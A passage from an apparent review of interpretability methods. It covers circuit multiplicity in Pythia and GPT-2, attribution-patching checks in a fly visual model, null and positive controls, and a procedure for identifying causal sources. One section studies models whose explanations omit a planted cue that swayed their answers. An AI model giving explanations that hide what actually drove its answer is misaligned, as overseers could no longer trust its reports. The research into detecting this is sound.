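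Two separate groups of neurons can therefore be interchangeable parts of one sum rather than two mechanisms. Adding up the effects of single neurons predicted most of the variation between Yavuz's subsets. An analyst who found only one of these groups and called it the source of the answer would still be choosing arbitrarily.

### One mechanism or several?

Makou and colleagues tested directly whether different circuits reflect different mechanisms. They gave five Pythia language models a copying task. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model had to predict the target. There were five conditions, with words drawn from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture. The researchers found circuits using ACDC, an algorithm that patches connections one at a time and discards those that hardly change the output. Three runs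 for each model and condition gave 75 circuits.

Most of the difference between circuits in Pythia-1.4B came from repeating the search. On average, two circuits from the same band shared only 39% of all the connections that appeared in either, compared with 37% for two circuits from different bands.

The researchers then added the connections that appeared in only one band's circuit to the connections common to all conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the band where the connections had appeared and by 0.733 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of circuit performance in the four larger models. Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits are different samples of one mechanism.

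This conclusion depends on whether the test would have detected two mechanisms if they existed. To check, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that, in six models, copying depended on attention heads and table lookup depended on MLPs. When the researchers ran the full procedure on these models, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

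Another of their tests is weaker. They moved the whole residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another, and the output followed the transferred state at least 94% of the time in the larger models. But this result is from the layer where the transfer worked best, which in Pythia-410M was layer 23 of 24. That late in the network, the state would probably already contain the answer, whichever mechanism had produced it.

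Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a different conclusion by varying the method instead of the inputs. The study tested GPT-2 Small on predicting which of two names comes next. Mahale varied seven choices, including how to score connections, what to replace them with and how to measure success, and took every option from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement about its size and the layers it mainly used.

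Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers and the next most common placed it in late layers. When Mahale compared only the layers of circuits of the same size, 27.1% of pairs still differed.

Mahale also tested the idea that such circuits are interchangeable. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of examples on average. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

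$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the circuits' errors were unrelated. Here $\kappa$ was 0.015, which implies a $p_e$ of about 59.7%. Mahale therefore rejects the view that these circuits are one mechanism in different forms.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem. Makou and colleagues' circuits retained at least 80% of the model's accuracy in the four larger models. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten of 32,491 connections, and the least accurate were right on about half the examples. Poor circuits can fail on different examples for many reasons.

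Kappa was also close to zero for Mahale's accurate circuits, but we can learn little about them from it. Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time, with unrelated errors, agree on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 90.5\%$ of examples and have a kappa of zero. Two copies of one mechanism, damaged in different places, could produce this result. The same arithmetic weakens a check by Makou and colleagues, who found that pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in the larger models. Those circuits were 88% to 96% accurate on average, so they would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated.

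To reconcile the studies, researchers could apply the transfer test of Makou and colleagues to circuits found by different methods, using only circuits that reproduce the behaviour well. If connections selected by one method improved another method's circuit as much as they improved circuits found by their own method, the methods would probably be sampling the same mechanism. If they gave no benefit, as happened between the copying rule and the memorised table, the circuits would probably reflect different mechanisms. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160M, one of the models that Makou and colleagues used, which would remove one difference between the studies. Until then, neither result justifies treating a circuit from a single run as the source of a behaviour.

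### Replacing every connection in turn

Attribution scores are easiest to check in a network small enough for researchers to measure the effect of every connection. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) did this in flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system. Its wiring follows a map of real neurons, and researchers trained it to estimate motion in films. It has about 45,000 neurons but only 604 adjustable connections, each representing all the contacts from one cell type to another.

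Dhawan intervened on each connection separately and measured the share of a behaviour that was lost,

$$e_j = \frac{M - M_j}{M},$$

where $M$ is the model's normal response to motion and $M_j$ is its response after the intervention on connection $j$. The study covered ten trained versions of the model and two behaviours, a normal response to a moving pattern and an illusion in which motion seems to reverse.

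The result depends on what replaces the connection's current. Suppose a connection carries a current of 11 on the film under study and an average of 10 on other films. Setting the current to zero removes all 11, which tests whether the model's output depends on the current at all. Replacing it with the average removes only the 1 that is specific to this film, so it tests whether the output depends on that part.

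Attribution patching can estimate either effect by multiplying the gradient by the change in current, here 11 or 1. Dhawan compared scores built for each intervention, from attribution patching and from integrated gradients, with the measured effects of replacement:

| Score | Rank correlation, normal motion | Rank correlation, illusion | AUROC for the 20 most important connections |
|---|---|---|---|
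| Attribution patching, built for zeroing | 0.190 | 0.062 | 0.933 |
| Attribution patching, built for replacement | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.970 |
| Integrated gradients, built for zeroing | 0.122 | 0.007 | 0.918 |
| Integrated gradients, built for replacement | 0.565 | 0.385 | 0.947 |

Matching the score to the intervention raised the average rank correlation for attribution patching from 0.126 to 0.872. The version built for zeroing also correlated well with the effects of zeroing, at 0.900 and 0.886. The method was sound, but the mismatched score estimated the effect of a different intervention. The AUROC changed much less, so even a mismatched score identified the most important connections reasonably well, though not how much they mattered.

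Even with matched scores, integrated gradients and attribution patching missed important connections. The 20 most important connections for each of the two behaviours in each of the ten models make 400 in total. An analyst who examined only the 40 highest-scoring connections in each case would have missed 127 of the 400 (about a third) with integrated gradients and 72 (nearly a fifth) with attribution patching.

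A perfect ranking of single connections would not have been enough either, because single interventions do not show which connections have to work together. When Dhawan kept the connections with the largest measured effects and set all others to zero, the model needed a median of 320 of the 604 connections to respond correctly to at least six of eight test films.

A badly chosen replacement can also make a circuit look far too small. When Dhawan replaced the discarded connections with their average currents on the same film, a search found circuits in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. Only three of these circuits contained any path from the light-sensing cells to the output. In the other 13, information about the film must have come from the replacement currents, but an analyst would have credited it to the few remaining connections.

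### Searching for a circuit that is already known

If a method finds no source for a signal, either the source is absent or the method is too weak to detect it. Testing the method where a source is known to exist, as a positive control, helps to distinguish these possibilities.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on the information that caused the answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of that wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points, but at most 6.4% of explanations mentioned it. Eftekharizadeh could not tell from the explanations alone whether the model had used the cue without mentioning it, and so looked for components that carried it.

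The positive control came from earlier work on Qwen3-1.7B with a different kind of cue. While the model was choosing its answer, 24 of its 476 components recovered 91% of the cue's effect, 2.85 times as much as random components of the same types in the same layers. The recovery score measured the change in the model's prediction at a single position.

When Eftekharizadeh instead summed the changes over the whole sequence, the ratio fell to 1.28, and one randomly chosen component reproduced 104% of the effect. Because the full-sequence score could not locate even this circuit, a failure to detect the cue's influence with this score while the model was writing an explanation would not be evidence that the cue played no part in the explanation.

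The control is limited because it used only 35 questions and relied on the same attribution method to establish the circuit. Makou and colleagues avoided the second problem in their two-rule task by identifying the two groups of components with separate ablations before testing their search procedure.

### Searching where there is nothing to find

A null comparison runs the same analysis on a case where the proposed source is absent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity that seemed to reflect the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately tested many points without correcting for chance findings.

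*The Dead Salmons* reports a similar result with a BERT model whose weights were random. The model had learned nothing, but a probe trained on its activations could still predict better than chance whether a sentence from a film review was positive. Random weights do not erase the differences between words, so the probe itself could probably learn to associate words such as "awful" with negative reviews. High probe accuracy on a trained model therefore does not show that the model has learned to represent sentiment.

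The remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on $B$ randomised copies of the network. If $k$ copies score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k + 1}{B + 1}.$$

Twenty random copies of the network are enough to reach a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048. The size of the difference also matters. If a probe is 85% accurate on the trained network and about 80% accurate on the random copies, training accounts for only about 5 of the 35 percentage points by which the probe beats guessing.

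Random weights are only one kind of null, and a result can pass one and fail another. In a separate experiment, Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B to choose a country's capital from two options. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, so they apparently supplied a constant that the model needed, like the steady part of the current in the fly model, rather than storing facts about capitals.

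A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels is a stricter control than a random direction. In Llama-3.2-3B, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that predicted very accurately which option the expert had named. Removing it affected the next word of the explanation more than removing a random direction with similar statistical properties. Eftekharizadeh then fitted directions to the same activations with the option labels scrambled. These directions could not represent the expert's choice, but removing them reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect was not specific to that choice.

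A fair null also has to change the network by about as much as the direction being tested. In one test on Llama-3.2-1B, the direction for the cue had a larger effect than both nulls, a scrambled direction and a random one, as expected if the explanation uses the cue. But it also changed the activations roughly three times as much as the scrambled direction and twelve times as much as the random one, which could explain its larger effect.

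### A procedure for naming a source

*The Dead Salmons* gives a general definition of when such tests can single out one explanation. Let $q$ be a question about the network, such as what happens to the output if a certain unit is removed. Let $q(N)$ be the network's actual result and $S_e(q)$ the result that explanation $e$ predicts. If $D$ measures the difference between them, the explanation's average error is

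$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D\big(q(N), S_e(q)\big)\big].$$

The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest error. If at least one candidate predicts every result correctly, dropping questions leaves at least as many candidates that correctly predict all the remaining results. Breaking a tie requires a question for which the tied candidates predict different results.

An analyst starts by listing the candidate sources. For a signal that appears when sources A and B are both present, the list should include A alone, B alone, combinations of the two, and some other source. Leaving out a candidate can change the result, as Singh and colleagues found when they gave models a third possible source for an unusual state.

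Next, the analyst looks for inputs on which the competing source assignments make different predictions. Jayabahu's mixed fitting worked because it added trials on which the truth and the prescribed answer differed. Eftekharizadeh's main experiment lacked such inputs. Changing the option the expert named also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer, so the results could not separate the two effects.

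Some rivals predict the same output on every available input, and then the analyst has to intervene inside the network. The table shows what each rival predicts when A and B are both present:

| Rival explanation | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A drives the signal | Signal disappears | Signal stays | Signal disappears |
| Only B drives the signal | Signal stays | Signal disappears | Signal disappears |
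| Either one is enough | Signal stays | Signal stays | Signal disappears |
| Both are necessary | Signal disappears | Signal disappears | Signal disappears |
| Something else drives the signal | Signal stays | Signal stays | Signal stays |

Removing only A always leaves at least two candidate explanations. Removing each source separately still cannot distinguish "either one is enough" from "something else", so the analyst also has to remove both together. In the experiments on referred muscle pain, Laursen numbed the ankle and other researchers numbed the shin muscle, but neither study compared the separate and combined blocks in the same people.

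Effects are rarely all or nothing, so the analyst has to measure the size of each change, using a replacement value that fits the question. The same intervention should have an effect on a known source but not on a suitable null. A negative result is uninformative if the intervention also has no effect on the known source, and a positive result is uninformative if the effect on the null is equally large.

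More than one explanation may remain after these tests. For example, if the signal disappears only when both sources are missing, B may be a backup or a regular contributor. If the analyst cannot measure what B does in the normal run, the report should give both possibilities.

When the candidates come from different analysis settings, Mahale recommends deciding in advance which settings are defensible, running them all and reporting how often each conclusion appears. On the name task, 47.9% of the analyses that produced a circuit placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, 43.6% in late layers and 8.5% in middle layers. These shares depend on which settings the analyst included and how many of them produced a circuit, so they are not probabilities that each conclusion is true.
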